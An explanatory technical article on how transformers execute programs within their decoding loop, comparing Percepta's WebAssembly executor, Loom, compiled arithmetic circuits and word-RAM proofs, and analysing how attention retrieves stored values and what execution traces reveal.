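# Running programs inside a transformer's decoding loop, and what the execution trace makes visible

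## Two ways for a language model to run a program

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next piece is, and a program around it picks one. Such models write working software in many languages. Normally, an interpreter outside the model runs this software and returns the result to the model as text. An interpreter is a program that reads another program's instructions and carries them out one by one. In 2026 several groups built transformers (the type of network behind almost all current language models) that carry out a program's steps themselves. The choice between the two arrangements affects cost, reliability, and how much of a run a person can inspect afterwards.

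### How a transformer produces text

A transformer works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Running the token sequence through the network once is called a forward pass. According to *Breaking the Illusion of Identity in LLM Tooling* (2026), each pass produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampler draws one token. The surrounding software appends that token to the input and starts the next pass, in a cycle called the decoding loop. Nothing in the loop checks a token before later tokens depend on it.

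Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. Barring small numerical differences between machines, the same input therefore gives the same output, which is what one wants when adding numbers.

Inside the network, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Feed-forward layers and attention heads make these additions. A feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies again, which is enough to test a condition or combine two small numbers. Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and a query vector for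 the token being processed. It compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens and reads out their values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as new tokens arrive, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. It still has to search this cache, which keeps growing, at every step.

A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence. To run a program with a loop that runs a million times, a transformer has to use its layers repeatedly, feeding the result of each pass into the next, which the decoding loop already does.

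### The sum 3 + 5 by both routes

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) illustrates both ways with the same small task, adding 3 and 5. In the first, the model makes a tool call. It writes the command `python -c "print(3+5)"` token by token, like any other text. The software that runs the model, often called a harness, recognises the command, pauses generation and passes the code to a sandboxed interpreter, here an ordinary Python process with restricted access to the rest of the machine. Python computes the sum, the harness inserts the result, 8, into the model's context, and decoding resumes. The next forward pass processes the 8 like any earlier token.

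The model decided that a calculation was needed, wrote the program and read the answer, but did none of the arithmetic itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes this division of labour in Program of Thoughts, a method in which the model interprets the problem and writes a program, and an interpreter runs it to produce the final answer. Some systems also feed the interpreter's output back to the model so that it can revise its reasoning when execution reveals a fault. Python can be trusted to add 3 and 5, so the errors to worry about are a program that does not fit the question, the wrong choice of tool, or a correct result that the model misreads.

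In-model execution, the second route, also begins with the model writing a program. Percepta's version uses WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set into which compilers can translate languages such as C and C++. The program to add 3 and 5 has four instructions: put the constant 3 on a stack (a pile of values from which instructions take the topmost), put 5 on top of it, add the two, and output the result. The model then continues generating tokens without pausing, and these tokens record the program's run. This record, called the execution trace, contains an entry for the 3, an entry for the 5, and an entry for their sum, 8, followed by the output and a marker that the program has halted.

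On this route, the network itself executes each instruction, such as adding 3 to 5. Attention heads retrieve the values for the current instruction from earlier entries, and the network computes the next entry from them. Outside software doesn't interpret the program, but it still runs the passes, picks the highest-scoring token and appends it. In Percepta's case, it also searches the cache with a special method that makes long runs practical.

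### What Percepta published

Percepta is a young company that sells AI systems to institutions. The investment firm General Catalyst announced it in October 2025. Percepta's blog, *Field Notes* (2026), lists the post under "Research", with the date 11 March 2026 and a credit to Christos Tzamos "with others at Percepta". The post was not peer reviewed, and it ends by advertising jobs. That doesn't make the technical content wrong, and outsiders can examine code as well as prose, because Percepta had made a repository named transformer-vm public by late March.

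Tzamos claims that the system turns arbitrary C code into tokens, which a transformer then executes reliably for millions of steps at more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. The network he describes is tiny for a language model, with seven layers and vectors of 36 numbers. He builds it from standard components, and only its weights are special.

Apart from the toy sum, the main demonstration is Sudoku. Tzamos reports that a conventional solver, compiled to run on the transformer's interpreter, reaches 100% accuracy on the hard puzzles that learned systems struggle with, and solves a famously difficult puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. People wrote the solving algorithm, and a correct solver gets every puzzle right on any machine that executes it faithfully. The result is therefore evidence that the transformer can execute a program faithfully over a very long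 run, which is hard, but it is little evidence of whether transformers can work out how to solve Sudokus. Tzamos also states a general guarantee that if the compiled solver is correct, the transformer's execution of it is correct too, but the post gives no proof.

The post also leaves unclear how the weights were produced. *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) presents a competing machine of a different kind, and on its project page Turkcan notes that Percepta's text describes both "implementing" the interpreter in the weights and the model "learning" it. An algorithm can compute weights from a program or circuit, in which case they are called compiled weights, or a network can learn its weights from examples. Percepta's one-line repository description refers to compiling programs directly into transformer weights, which suggests that the weights were compiled.

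The post also uses "the model" for two different things in its comparison. For tool calls, the phrase means a general language model that understands a request and decides to write code. For execution inside the decoding loop, it means the network Tzamos specifies, which is a dedicated executor. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, classes this network as a specialised virtual machine rather than a general language model. Tzamos lists pairing a fast executor with a slower, more general model as a possible future use. The post therefore demonstrates execution inside a transformer's decoding loop, but not an assistant that discusses a problem, writes a program for it and runs the program in the same set of weights.

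In the post's best-known passage, Tzamos calls tool use "opaque" because the model hands over control and gets back "a black-box answer". He calls in-model execution "transparent" because "every intermediate step appears in the trace". This contrast combines two independent claims. The first is that tool calls hide the steps of a run, though an ordinary interpreter can log its steps too. The second is that the trace contains every step and that a reader can learn from it what the machine did.

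### Three designs that go by the same name

The phrase "a computer inside a transformer" now refers to at least three different constructions, and the transparency claim applies to only one.

In Percepta's construction, the model writes out the program's execution as tokens. The program arrives as input, the weights hold an interpreter, and each step leaves an entry in the output that later steps can look up. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, reach a similar arrangement by training a transformer of 59.5 million parameters to execute MicroPy, a small language of their own that can express any computation. The network receives the definitions and the current state and writes the next step. When a sub-computation finishes, a rule outside the network deletes its intermediate steps from the context and keeps only the result. This saves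 space, but anyone who wants to read the whole run has to save the steps as they are produced. Percepta's trace only grows, so it still contains every step at the end.

Loom, Turkcan's machine, runs a program by repeatedly passing a hidden state through its layers, without producing output tokens. The computer's entire state, including the program, its data and the program counter (the number that marks which instruction comes next), is stored in one table of numbers, by default 155 rows by 1,024 columns. Each pass through eight layers executes one instruction. The layers fetch the instruction, read its operands, do the arithmetic, write the result to memory and update the program counter. The resulting table is the input to the next pass, and the machine stops when the counter reaches zero. New values overwrite old ones, as in an ordinary computer, so the table never grows and holds no record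 of how it reached its present contents.

Loom's state is still readable. Between instructions, every entry that a program can change is meant to be +1 or −1, representing a binary digit, and Turkcan documents which rows hold what. The project page offers a debugger that steps through compiled C one instruction at a time and displays the state as it changes. But a history exists only if an outside program copies the table after each pass. In Percepta's design, running the program always produces the record, because the earlier tokens are the machine's memory.

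Sah's work belongs to the remaining type, in which the weights contain one fixed procedure and the model emits only its output. His "CPU" contains arithmetic circuits for adding, subtracting and multiplying whole numbers. He computes the circuits' weights directly, without training, and merges them into existing language models of 3 and 4 billion parameters, where they occupy extra coordinates alongside the model's own residual stream. On 6-digit problems he reports 99.17% accuracy in one model and 100% in the other. The model gives the answer in the middle of a sentence and continues writing. A user who asks for 3 + 5 sees an 8, without earlier entries showing the operands 3 and 5. Users also cannot supply their own programs. Sah notes that loops without a fixed bound would need a recurrent trace of the kind Percepta uses. This reflects the same limit on sequential work in a single pass.

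In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) instead had an AI agent write new attention heads and feed-forward neurons into small language models. Each sits behind a gate designed to output exactly zero when the task is absent, so that nothing extra enters the residual stream on unrelated text. One such implant, with 100 heads and 6,252 neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, correctly multiplies two 20-digit numbers, returning all 40 digits. The unmodified model cannot do this even when it reasons step by step. That failure gives some support to the complaint that opens Tzamos's post, that language models without tools are bad at plain calculation, although a model this small provides little evidence about the largest ones.

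The same preprint also shows how an answer-only design can hide errors. The agent's implants for addition solved every problem in the final test, but the agent itself reported that they can fail on a run of five to eight neighbouring columns whose digits each sum to 9. A carry from the right passes straight through such columns, so the circuit has to detect it from many columns away, and its range is limited. Random test numbers seldom contain such a run. When the circuit does fail on one, the user gets a wrong sum with no working that would show the lost carry.

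The most useful way to classify these systems is by what they output while the program runs, since neither the origin of the weights nor the location of the program determines which design a system follows. Percepta's and Xu's machines both write out their runs, although Percepta's appears to be compiled and Xu's is trained. Tzamos suggests that future versions could hold a program in the weights instead of reading it as tokens, and such a machine might or might not emit its steps. Newer projects are even harder to classify. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists two, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into a general language model, and another that compiles in a file system.

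### Where the idea comes from

The written-out run goes back to *Show Your Work* (2021), in which Nye, Andreassen and colleagues trained transformers to write intermediate steps into a "scratchpad" before answering. Models had done well on tasks they could finish in one pass but badly on those that needed many steps, and the scratchpad dramatically improved results on tasks ranging from long addition to executing programs. However, a scratchpad preserves intermediate results without constraining or validating the move from one state to the next (*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, 2026). By 2025 this line of work had grown to include Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model whose training included Python execution traces from more than 120 million functions (*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*, 2026). The looped machine began with *Looped Transformers as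 Programmable Computers* (2023), in which Giannou, Rajput and colleagues set a transformer's weights by hand and ran it in a loop on an input that served as a "punchcard" of instructions and memory. Xu and colleagues class that work as a result about expressiveness, meaning that it established what a transformer can represent but left open whether training would ever find it. Answer-only circuits descend from RASP (2021), a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer, and Tracr (2023), which compiles RASP programs into the weights of small, purpose-built transformers. Percepta's machine draws on the first two of these lines, taking visible steps from the scratchpad and an instruction set from the programmable computer.

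## How a growing list of tokens holds a program's state

An ordinary processor changes its memory in place, so when a loop counter goes from 4 to 5, the 5 replaces the 4. A transformer's decoding loop can't do this because it only adds tokens to the end of the sequence. Tzamos compares this to a notebook in which every step of a calculation goes on a new line. The writer can look back at earlier lines but cannot change them.

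A list that only grows can still represent a state that changes. Each write to a memory cell adds a record with the cell's address and new value, and the cell's current value is the one in its latest record. For a counter that moves up and down by small amounts, each step can record just the change, and the current value is the sum of all changes so far. The list therefore determines the program's full state at any moment, even though no single place in the list contains it.

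### The sum 3 + 5, line by line

The W3C specifies WebAssembly as a stack machine, whose instructions work on an implicit operand stack. An addition always takes the top two numbers on the stack, so the instruction doesn't have to specify them. WebAssembly programs also have a separate memory, which load and store instructions access by address.

The instruction names in the example begin with `i32`, which stands for a 32-bit (four-byte) integer. The listing shows each byte as two hexadecimal digits, with the least significant byte first, so 3 appears as `03 00 00 00`. WebAssembly also uses this byte order when it reads or writes memory, according to WAT Docs' *Execution Model*, a guide to the language's text format.

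The table lists each instruction with the tokens the model emits for it. The last column shows the contents of the stack. This column is not part of the trace, so a reader has to work it out.

| Instruction in the program | Tokens added to the trace | Stack afterwards, bottom first |
|---|---|---|
| `i32.const 03 00 00 00` | `03 00 00 00` and `commit(+1,sts=1,bt=0)` | 3 |
| `i32.const 05 00 00 00` | `05 00 00 00` and `commit(+1,sts=1,bt=0)` | 3, 5 |
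| `i32.add 00 00 00 00` | `08 00 00 00` and `commit(-1,sts=1,bt=0)` | 8 |
| `output 00 00 00 00` | `out(08)` | not shown |
| none | `halt` | not shown |

The first instruction puts the constant 3 on the stack. The model copies the constant's four bytes from the program into the trace, one token per byte, and ends the record with a commit token. The +1 in this token is evidently the change in stack depth, since the stack now holds one more value. The second instruction does the same with 5.

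The addition needs no constant, so the four zero bytes after `i32.add` are presumably padding that gives every instruction the same length. The model takes the 3 and the 5 from their records, adds them and emits the bytes of 8, a number that appears nowhere in the program. The addition removes two values from the stack and puts one back, which accounts for the −1. The entry contains the result but not the operands or the name of the operation, so a reader needs the program and the two earlier records to see that this 8 is 3 + 5 and not, say, 2 × 4.

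Even this tiny run overwrites a value when it puts the 8 in the lowest position of the stack, where the 3 was. Both records remain in the trace, and the later one gives the current value.

The output and halt entries have no commit token, so the listing doesn't show whether the 8 leaves the stack. It makes no difference, because no instructions are left to run.

Tzamos does not define the fields `sts` and `bt` in the post. Judging by the letters, they might stand for "store to stack" and "branch taken". That would fit the values here, because all three commit tokens follow a result that goes onto the stack, and the program contains no branches. But three identical pairs of values are too few to test this guess.

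### Counters as running sums

The trace never gives a value's stack position, so the machine computes it by adding up the changes in stack depth recorded in the commit tokens. Before the addition, the changes are +1 and +1, so the depth is 2 and the operands are in positions 2 and 1. After the addition, the changes sum to 1, so the result is in position 1.

Tzamos also uses running sums for the instruction pointer, his name for the program counter, and for the depth of the call stack. An ordinary instruction moves the pointer forward by one, and a jump moves it by the distance to the target. The stack depth increases when a function starts and decreases when it returns.

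Attention can compute such a sum because a head whose keys are all identical gives every token the same weight, and therefore returns the average of their values. Multiplying the average by the number of tokens gives the sum. When the model has emitted the third commit token, the trace has 15 tokens. Twelve are bytes, which change nothing and count as 0, and the three commit tokens contribute +1, +1 and −1. The average is 1/15, and 15 times 1/15 gives a stack depth of 1. (In a real run the program's own tokens also count towards the total, with a value of 0 each, which leaves the result the same.)

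Running sums keep the trace short because a small change takes up less room than a full address, but they make single entries harder to read. Someone who starts in the middle of a long trace sees a value and a −1, and has to add up every change from the start to find where in the stack the value belongs. A single wrong increment would also shift every later stack position, whereas a wrong address damages only the cells involved, at least until the program uses them.

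### An example with memory and a jump

Unlike the sum 3 + 5, the following program uses memory and has a loop. It uses a simplified notation for illustration, which is not the format of any system discussed here.

- Instruction 0: set memory cell 7 to 2.
- Instruction 1: subtract 1 from cell 7.
- Instruction 2: if cell 7 is not 0, go to instruction 1.
- Instruction 3: output cell 7.
- Instruction 4: halt.

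The run takes seven steps, and each adds one entry to the trace. Again, a reader or the machine can work out the last two columns from the entries so far.

| Entry | Instruction executed | Added to the trace | Cell 7 afterwards | Next instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | cell 7 = 2, pointer +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | cell 7 = 1, pointer +1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | pointer −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | cell 7 = 0, pointer +1 | 0 | 2 |
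| 5 | 2 | pointer +1 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | output 0, pointer +1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | halt | 0 | none |

Entry 1 is a plain write. Entry 2 reads and overwrites cell 7. The machine finds the cell's latest value, the 2 in entry 1, subtracts 1 and appends the result as a new record. Entry 1 stays in place, and its pointer change still counts towards the running sum, but no later step will read its value for cell 7.

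The same instruction produces entries 3 and 5, which differ because the state changed between them. At entry 3, the latest record of cell 7 contains a 1, so the program jumps back and the pointer changes by −1. At entry 5, the latest record contains a 0, so the program goes on to the next instruction. The output instruction also reads cell 7. The trace now has three records of that cell, with the values 2, 1 and 0, and the machine has to use the last one. If it used entry 2 instead, it would output 1, even though every record in the trace would still be correct.

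### The general result

To show that the method works for any program, theorists use the word-RAM, an abstract computer that resembles a real processor. It has a fixed number of registers, storage that instructions work on directly, and 2^w memory cells. Each register or cell holds a w-bit number, where w is the word size, typically 32 or 64 in real processors. Its instructions set a register to a constant, do arithmetic, compare numbers, read or write the memory cell whose address is in a register, jump if a register is not zero, or halt.

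Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, proves that for every word-RAM there is a transformer that reproduces its runs through the decoding loop. If the word-RAM halts after t steps and outputs |y| words, the transformer generates O((t + |y|)w) tokens, which means the trace length is at most proportional to t + |y| times the word size w. The theorem applies to transformers whose attention heads read only the latest token with an exactly matching key, which is what finding the latest record requires.

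The trace is a log of all writes. Each step begins with a marker token. If the instruction changes a register or a memory cell, the trace then records `reg` or `mem`, the address in binary, a colon, the new value in binary and a closing `#`. The marker `pc` and the number of the next instruction, also in binary, come next. Brösamle writes this number out in full at every step, whereas Percepta's machine keeps a running sum.

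His example uses 3-bit words and runs a program that doubles the number 2. In the third step, the program adds register 0 to itself, and the transformer emits `step reg 000 : 100 # pc 011`. Register 0 now holds 4 (binary 100), and instruction 3 (binary 011) comes next. Each bit is a separate token, so this one addition takes 14 tokens. The next step stores the 4 in memory cell 1, which held the input. The full run of five instructions takes 81 tokens, including the output.

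An ordinary step takes at most 3w + 5 tokens, with w bits each for the address, the value and the next instruction, plus five markers. With 32-bit words that is 101 tokens. At the end, the transformer writes out the result with one record for each word of output, so the total also depends on the output length |y|. For a run of t steps, the exact bound on the number of generated tokens is t(3w + 5) + (|y| + 1)(2w + 3) + 2.

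The proof relies on a short lemma, which states that any address holds the value in its latest record, or zero if it has no record. This is true because all registers and cells start at zero, except for the memory cells that contain the input, and the prompt lists those cells in the same record format. After that, the state changes only when an instruction writes, and each write adds a record, in order. So at the start of a step, the transformer needs only the number of the current instruction, the registers that the instruction uses and, for a load, one memory cell. The instruction number appears directly before the step marker. The transformer computes the whole result at the step marker, and the tokens that follow spell it out.

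Brösamle builds each transformer for one program, with a neuron for each instruction, whereas Percepta's machine reads the program from its prompt. Brösamle's trace therefore contains instruction numbers but not the instructions themselves, so a reader needs a copy of the program to interpret it. Such a transformer can still run other programs if the one built into it is an interpreter.

### Tokens per instruction

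Percepta's machine uses at most five tokens per instruction, according to Tzamos, while Brösamle's uses as many as 101 with the same word size. Much of the gap arises because each of Percepta's value tokens holds a byte, so a 32-bit number takes four tokens instead of 32. The rest arises because Percepta's format records less. Four bytes for the value and one commit token reach the limit of five, which leaves no room for the number of the next instruction or a full address.

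A Percepta entry cannot spell out both the address and the value of a memory write, because 32 bits for each would take eight byte tokens in total. The address has to come from somewhere else, most likely the stack, where WebAssembly programs put it before a store. The post contains no trace of a memory write, so the exact arrangement is unclear. Tzamos says a step can also read intermediate results that the attention layers computed at earlier tokens. These results are in the KV cache but not in the trace's text, so a reader would have to recompute them.

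*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026) proved a similar theorem before Brösamle. Its trace also logs each write as an address and a value. It treats the program counter as memory cell 0 and the registers as cells with negative addresses, so one type of record covers the entire state. For w-bit words, an instruction takes O(w) tokens if the program uses only addition, subtraction, shifts and bitwise logic, and O(w²) if it also uses multiplication, division or remainders.

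Brösamle's bound stays at O(w) even with multiplication because his transformer completes the multiplication within a single forward pass. It has 2w + 6 layers, or 70 for 32-bit words, and handles one bit of the multiplier in each of w successive layers, so only the product appears in the trace. Li and colleagues keep the number of layers fixed whatever the word size, so a long calculation has to run over several forward passes, and their format allows scratch tokens for intermediate work before the final record. A shorter trace can therefore mean that more of the computation happens between tokens, where the trace doesn't record it. Comparing two machines by tokens per instruction reveals little about their efficiency unless one also compares the size of a forward pass.

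Word size limits how short a trace of this kind can be. Li and colleagues point out that writing a w-bit number with a fixed alphabet takes a number of tokens proportional to w, so a run of t steps that writes a word at each step needs on the order of t × w tokens. Their construction reaches this bound for programs without multiplication. Percepta's five tokens are consistent with the bound because its word size is fixed at 32 bits and its larger alphabet only divides the count by eight.

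### Why Turing machines gave longer traces

Earlier proofs that transformers can carry out any computation, by Pérez and colleagues in 2021 and by Merrill and Sabharwal in 2024, had the transformer simulate a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a tape of symbols and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time and moves at most one cell per step. A Turing machine can compute anything a word-RAM can, but it can't jump to an address, so the head has to move one cell at a time to reach a distant cell.

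A word-RAM program that runs for t steps can use a length of tape proportional to t, and any step may move the head from one end to the other. Li and colleagues therefore calculate that this route needs O(t²) tokens, one for each step of the Turing machine. Sorting n items takes O(n log n) steps on a word-RAM and up to O(n² log n) on a Turing machine simulating one. For a program of a million steps, t² is a trillion. Brösamle's format needs about 101 million tokens for the same program with 32-bit words, and Percepta's needs at most five million.

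The slowness of these constructions comes from the Turing machine they simulate, not from the append-only format. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares several of them, and in most, the number of tokens is proportional, or nearly so, to the number of steps the Turing machine takes. The exception, by Jiang and colleagues (2026), needs exponentially many tokens. The word-RAM proofs keep the log but replace the tape with addresses, which works well with attention because a head can read from any earlier position in a single step.

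### What never overwriting costs

An append-only trace grows with a program's running time, however little memory the program uses. If the program in the illustration counted down from a million instead of from 2, it would still use one memory cell, but its trace would have about two million entries. Half of them would be records of that cell, and only the latest record would matter. Percepta's hard Sudoku has 81 squares, but its trace could reach roughly 5.4 million tokens, assuming 30,000 tokens a second and the three minutes that Tzamos gives as an upper limit.

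The software around the model doesn't have to keep all of this available for lookups. In Brösamle's construction, each new record of a cell has the same key as the old one, so the software can replace the old value in its lookup table. He shows that there are at most 3s + 6w + 25 different keys, where s is the number of registers and memory cells the program uses. The working storage therefore depends on the program's memory, while the emitted text still contains every step. The machine can continue without the old text, so whoever runs it can save or discard that text.

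Another approach is to remove tokens from the context. In *PENCIL: Long Thoughts with Short Memory* (2025), Yang, Srebro and colleagues let a model mark off a sub-computation with three special tokens: one to open it, one to separate the working from the answer, and one to close it. When the model emits the closing token, a fixed rule deletes the working and all three markers, leaving the answer attached to whatever came before the sub-computation. For example, a model that has to add 2 × 3 and 4 × 5 could open a sub-computation for the first product, write out the steps, give the answer 6 and close it. When it starts on 4 × 5, the context contains the original problem and the 6. Sub-computations can be nested, like function calls in ordinary programs. The MicroPy machine of Xu and colleagues deletes finished sub-computations in the same way.

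Brösamle and Eckstein treat PENCIL as one form of a more general method, summarised chain of thought. In their version, the model ends each stretch of working with a summary and starts the next stretch from that summary alone. In the illustration, a summary after entry 5 would need to record only that cell 7 holds 0 and that instruction 3 comes next. They prove that a transformer can simulate a Turing machine this way with a context proportional to s, the number of tape cells used, and a total number of generated tokens proportional to the input length plus t, the number of steps. They list the same growth in t and s for PENCIL.

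Each summary repeats the whole state, which takes about s tokens. If the model executes about s steps between summaries, the summaries only roughly double the output. The context never has to hold much more than one summary and the steps that follow it.

Deleting tokens also removes part of the record of the run. If the model had closed the first sub-computation above with 7 instead of 6, the final context would contain the wrong product but none of the steps that led to it. A reader could find the error by multiplying 2 by 3 again, but could not see which step went wrong. Later steps would use the 7 like any other value. A faulty summary is worse because it replaces the whole state and leaves nothing in the context to check it against.

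As with the MicroPy machine, the surrounding software can save every token to a file before the rule deletes it. The file is then as long as the full trace would have been, but the model doesn't have to search it. For PENCIL, the file should also include the marker tokens, which show where each deletion took place. Without them, a reader cannot work out which tokens were still in the context at a given step.

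## How attention fetches a stored value

To carry out the next instruction, a transformer needs a few values stored among thousands or millions of earlier tokens. Attention is the only part of the network that can reach them. Tzamos describes each attention head as a shared array. While processing a token, the head writes one value at the index set by the token's key and may then read one value at the index set by its query.

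### One machine step

In the program for 3 + 5, the addition is instruction 2, counting from 0. When the machine reaches it, the trace already has records of the 3 and the 5.

1. Running sums over the trace give the instruction pointer, which is 2, and the stack depth, which is also 2.
2. A head uses the pointer as an address and fetches instruction 2, `i32.add`, from the prompt.
3. Two heads use the depth to find stack positions 2 and 1, and fetch the 5 and the 3.
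4. A feed-forward layer adds them.
5. The output layer gives the token `08` the highest score, and the decoding loop appends it.

The other three bytes and the commit token take four more passes.

These operations can't all happen in one layer, because a head computes its query from what earlier layers have written to the residual stream. A head can't read stack position 2 until an earlier layer has computed that the depth is 2. *WASM Interpreter Transformer*, an independent build inspired by Percepta's post, spreads the work over seven layers and computes the depth three layers before it fetches the operands. The austegard.com post *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* reports that four heads are enough for a minimal machine: one each for the instruction, its argument, the stack value and the stack pointer. The post describes how a software architect had an AI system rebuild Percepta's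 machine from the published description alone.

### The lookup by address

Suppose the machine has to read address i. Every earlier write to an address j has left a key in the cache, and the head needs a score that is highest when j equals i. In Tzamos's construction the key is (2j, −j²) and the query is (i, 1). Attention multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds the products:

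score = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

The i² is the same for every key, so only the squared distance between the two addresses makes a difference. This distance is 0 when j = i and at least 1 for every other whole number. For i = 3, the scores are:

| Address j | Key | Score 2ij − j² | Score with +j² by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 9 | 27 |
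| 4 | (8, −16) | 8 | 40 |
| 5 | (10, −25) | 5 | 55 |

The last column is there because at least one online copy of the post omits the minus sign and gives the key as (2j, j²). With that key the score would be (i + j)² − i², which grows with j, so every read would fetch from the highest address in use. Tzamos calls the quadratic term a penalty, which makes sense only with the minus sign.

Each key has two coordinates and lies on a parabola. Every point on a parabola is the furthest one out in some direction, so a query can select any key by pointing in the direction where that key is furthest out. With only one coordinate, the score would be a plain product, and the highest score would always go to the largest or smallest key, depending on the sign of the query, so no query could select an address in the middle.

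This key predates Percepta's work. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of techniques for writing algorithms into transformer weights, credits it to a 2024 construction by Barceló and colleagues, who used it to look up positions in a sequence.

The formula always finds the closest address in the cache, which is a problem if the program reads a cell it has never written. With records for addresses 1, 2, 4 and 5 only, a read of address 3 produces a tie between 2 and 4. Fresh WebAssembly memory contains zeros, so the right result is 0, and the machine needs a way to detect that the address doesn't match. It can store the address along with each value and compare it with the requested address after the read. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses keys made of binary digits and a score that counts matching digits. A complete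 match always has the same score, so the library can add a null key that supplies a default value when nothing matches. A fixed null key can't do this for the parabola, because the score of a correct match is i², which changes with the address.

### Sums from averages

The pointer and the stack depth in step 1 are running sums, which the machine computes by averaging the recorded changes over all t tokens so far and multiplying by t.

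The network computes both t and the average as it runs, but an ordinary feed-forward layer multiplies such numbers only by fixed weights, not by each other. In Percepta's gated layers, each unit computes two numbers from its input, replaces the first (the gate) with 0 if it is negative, and multiplies the two. When the gate is t and the second number is the average, the product is the sum.

The machine could skip this for lookups. Suppose the depth is 2 after 10 tokens, so the average is 0.2. For every key, the query (0.2, 0.1) gives one tenth of the score that (2, 1) would give, so the same key scores highest. The 0.1 is 1/t, which a head can get by averaging a value that is 1 at the first token and 0 everywhere else. The machine still needs the true depth and its square to make new keys.

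*WASM Interpreter Transformer* has a head that adds up all past values instead of averaging them, so the head no longer uses standard attention. The machine in the austegard.com post attends to the previous position, reads the last pointer value and adds the latest change. The post describes this method as simpler than averaging and needing less computation.

### When a program writes to the same address twice

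The key (2j, −j²) doesn't depend on time, so two writes to the same address have identical keys and scores. Tzamos wants the lookup to return the value "most recently stored at index i", but his stated rule for ties would average the two values.

For memory this would be fatal. In the earlier countdown example, cell 7 goes from 2 to 1 to 0, and the program loops until it reads a 0. With averaging, the second subtraction would start from 1.5, the average of 2 and 1, and store 0.5. In exact arithmetic the average after n records is 3 − (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n). This is never exactly 0, so the program would never leave its loop. (A real machine writes whole bytes, so it would have to round, and would go wrong in some other way.)

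But the machine still needs averaging for its running sums. The keys in a sum head are all equal, so every token ties. If the software resolved every tie in favour of the latest token, the sum heads would return only the latest change.

The usual fix is to make the keys slightly different. Li and colleagues use an offset that grows with every write but always stays below 1. It fits into two coordinates if the key becomes (2j, −j² + t/T), where t is the write's position in the sequence and T is a number larger than any position in the run. Since the query's second coordinate is 1, the offset is added directly to the score. For example, suppose T = 100, with writes to address 3 at positions 10 and 50 and a write to address 4 at position 99. A read of address 3 gives these writes scores of 9.1, 9.5 and 8.99, respectively. The later write to address 3 scores highest, and a write to a neighbouring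 address can't exceed it because its score before the offset is 1 lower. Yang and colleagues list a bias of 1/(t + 1), added or subtracted depending on which end of the sequence should be preferred. This doesn't require a maximum length, but the difference between consecutive positions shrinks roughly as 1/t².

Some builds avoid the tie in other ways. In *llm provable computer*, each address has its own history of writes, and the query picks the highest step number in that history. Attention only finds the latest write, so another part of the system has to select the right history. *WASM Interpreter Transformer* works out where to fetch each local variable from by analysing the program before the run. This works because the build supports no jump instructions, so the order of writes is known in advance. In a loop, the latest write to a variable would be in a different place on each pass.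 Brösamle's attention is defined to return the latest value whose key matches exactly, so it avoids the tie.

Tzamos doesn't explain which method Percepta uses. Percepta's code must contain some rule beyond the one in the post, because a machine that averaged repeated writes couldn't keep a loop counter, let alone run a Sudoku solver for minutes.

### Hard-max in the text, softmax in the code

The construction assumes hard-max attention, which gives weight only to the highest-scoring key. But the post's PyTorch code uses `nn.MultiheadAttention`, the library's standard attention module, which applies softmax. Softmax gives every key some weight, proportional to e raised to its score.

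With the parabolic key, the weights are proportional to e^(−β(i − j)²), where β is the inverse temperature, a factor that multiplies all scores. If every address has exactly one record, and ignoring the ends of the range, the correct address gets a share of

1 / (1 + 2e^(−β) + 2e^(−4β) + 2e^(−9β) + ...)

At β = 1, the correct address gets 56% of the attention, and each direct neighbour gets about 21%. If cell 3 contains 0 and cells 2 and 4 both contain 200, with zeros elsewhere, reading cell 3 returns 83. At β = 10, the correct address gets 99.99%, and the same read returns about 0.02. Standard attention divides each score by the square root of the key's dimension, here √2, so unless the model's weights correct for this, the correct address gets only 47% at β = 1.

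These percentages are too favorable for a real run, because in an append-only trace every old record keeps its weight. Suppose cell 4 is a loop counter with a million records, and cell 3 has one. At β = 10, each record of cell 4 has only 0.0045% of the weight of the record for cell 3, but together they have 45 times as much, so a read of cell 3 returns mostly the loop counter's values. To keep the error below half a unit for byte values, β must be a little over 20 here, and the required β grows with the logarithm of the trace length.

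Multiplying the scores by a large enough factor solves this. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* uses a factor of 9,999. Since e^(−9999) is too small for even a 64-bit float, every key that scores at least 1 below the highest gets a weight of exactly zero. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) also puts a factor in front of the parabola 2ij − j², and bounds the remaining error when the stored values are bounded.

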